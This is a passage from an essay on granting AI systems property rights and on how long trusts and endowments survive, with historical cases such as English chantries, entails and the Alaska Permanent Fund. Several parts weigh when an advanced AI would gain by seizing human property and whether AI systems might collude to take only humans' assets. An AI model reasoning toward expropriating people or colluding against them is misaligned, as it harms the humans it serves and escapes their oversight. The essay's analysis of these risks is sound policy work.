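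Some writers want AI systems to own property so that these systems have a reason to protect everyone's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law puts people and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would be safest if it disabled the other first, even though both would do better in peace. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. Both sides could then make many small, profitable trades, and each would lose future trade by attacking.

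Suppose, for illustration, that trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI system, and that seizing their property would bring a one-time gain of 10. If the system values each year's trade at 95 percent of the year before, trading forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20 units, so the system does better by trading. If people become so unproductive that trade is worth only 0.1 a year, the total falls to 2, and the system does better by seizing the property.

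The proposal therefore depends on people having something to sell. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that a key question is whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. People with a comparative advantage are worth hiring even if AI is better at every job, because the AI has more valuable things to do. But that does not help people whose work is worth less than the food and space they need.

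Assadi drops this condition in *The case for AI property rights*. He thinks AI systems would leave human owners alone even if people produced nothing, because taking their property would make all property less secure. Filan (2026) asked him to defend this view in *48*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk.

Assadi's example was Alaska, whose property he valued at roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and divide it among themselves, but each would then fear losing its own property next. He also pointed to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

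Filan objected that Alaskans do useful work and resemble other Americans. AI systems, Filan argued, could take property only from those who produced nothing, so those who were still productive would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that today's advanced AI would eventually become obsolete too, and would want to keep its savings. A rule that allowed taking property from idle owners would therefore threaten every AI system that expected newer models to replace it. Filan wondered whether AI systems could avoid obsolescence through upgrades that people can't have. Assadi saw no reason to assume that people couldn't have them.

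Mowshowitz suggests that AI systems could draw a different line, agreeing to respect each other's property and take only what belongs to humans. He argues that groups with wealth but little power have often been treated this way. This possibility is the most serious problem for Assadi's argument, because an AI system that became obsolete would still be an AI system, so its property would still be protected.

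Property rights for AI would also take some assets away from trusts. Assadi would give these rights only to AI systems with lasting goals of their own, but nobody could own those systems, and they could demand wages and refuse work. A trust that had invested in them would lose them, though it could keep its land and its shares in other businesses. The AI systems would then save and compete with human owners, which Millidge wants to prevent. The choice between Assadi's and Millidge's positions depends on whether AI would be more dangerous as a rival owner or as a capable outsider with no property to lose.

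### How states have treated old claims

Governments have taken old endowments before without destroying property law. In medieval England, wealthy people endowed chantries, which paid priests to pray for their founders' souls, usually forever. Parliament passed acts in 1545 and 1547 that let the Crown seize them. In the second act, Parliament condemned the belief in purgatory that chantries relied on, but the government also needed money for war. It closed more than 2,000 chantries and sold much of their land.

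The founders had written clear instructions, and many priests were still following them. The law that protected the endowments changed because the people in power no longer accepted their purpose.

The chantries are evidence against Assadi's view. The Crown seized property from one class of owner, and other landowners bought it instead of resisting the seizure. When Mary I restored Catholicism a few years later, the buyers kept their land. Seizing property from a well-defined group can even give the buyers a reason to support the new order.

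The abolition of entails was gentler. Virginia ended them in 1776 at Thomas Jefferson's urging. Whoever held the land became its full owner, and the relatives next in line lost their claims. In England, an 1882 act let the current holder of a family estate sell the land, but the money from the sale stayed in trust for the family, so the heirs kept the value of their claims. Trammell and Patel note that most of the Western world has since abolished entails.

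Alaska shows that a fund can survive while its beneficiaries lose income. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Residents have received yearly dividends since 1982, and a state law set the formula for calculating them. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, cutting each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*, holding that the dividend depends on the legislature's yearly budget and the governor's veto.

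The constitution protected the fund's principal but gave nobody a right to a particular payment. Alaskans could vote and the fund had plenty of money, but the state still paid less than the full dividend. A beneficiary of a private trust is in a stronger position, because a trustee who withheld half of Daniel's income would have to answer to a court. A citizen who owns shares outright also depends less on a yearly political decision. But a legislature can tax the trust or the shares.

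Some old claims to property have survived. The 1547 act that dissolved the chantries spared the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, and several still have medieval endowments. In 1819 the US Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking over Dartmouth College, ruling that the college's charter was a contract the state could not rewrite. Dartmouth and the English colleges had living members and powerful supporters who wanted them to continue, whereas the chantries' main beneficiaries were dead. Human beneficiaries in an AI economy would be alive, but they might have few powerful supporters.

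### The arithmetic of survival

The small yearly risks that wear out a trust's instructions can also destroy the trust itself. Suppose each fund has the same chance every year of losing its assets to a government or drifting away from its purpose for good. The proportion still intact is then:

*proportion intact = (1 − yearly risk)^years*

| Yearly risk | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
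|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

We have no reliable count of failed funds, so we can't tell which row of the table is right. The choice matters because at an annual risk of 0.5 percent, more than a third of funds survive 200 years, while at 2 percent only about one in fifty do. Risk also varies over time. A chantry founded in 1350 faced little danger of seizure for most of two centuries, and then nearly all chantries disappeared together.

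A settlor might accept poor odds because a surviving fund could be very large. At 5 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of failure, $1 million has a 37 percent chance of becoming about $131 million in 100 years and a 63 percent chance of failing, for an average of about $48 million. That average might satisfy a philanthropist who cares only about the total, but it would do little to reassure Ruth's descendants, who have one trust and would have no wages to fall back on.

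Spreading the money helps if the risks are separate. With five equal funds in five countries, each with a 1 percent risk of being lost each year, the chance that at least one lasts 100 years is about 90 percent. The expected amount of money that survives does not change, but the family is much less likely to lose everything. Five funds in one country would give almost no protection against a law like the 1547 act.

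AI management could link risks that used to be separate. If trustees in all five countries used the same model, one faulty update could change how they all interpreted Ruth's instructions. Faster growth might also bring political upheaval sooner. If a decade of AI-driven change carried as much risk as a century at 1 percent a year, only 37 percent of funds would last ten years, and many would fail while their settlors were still alive.
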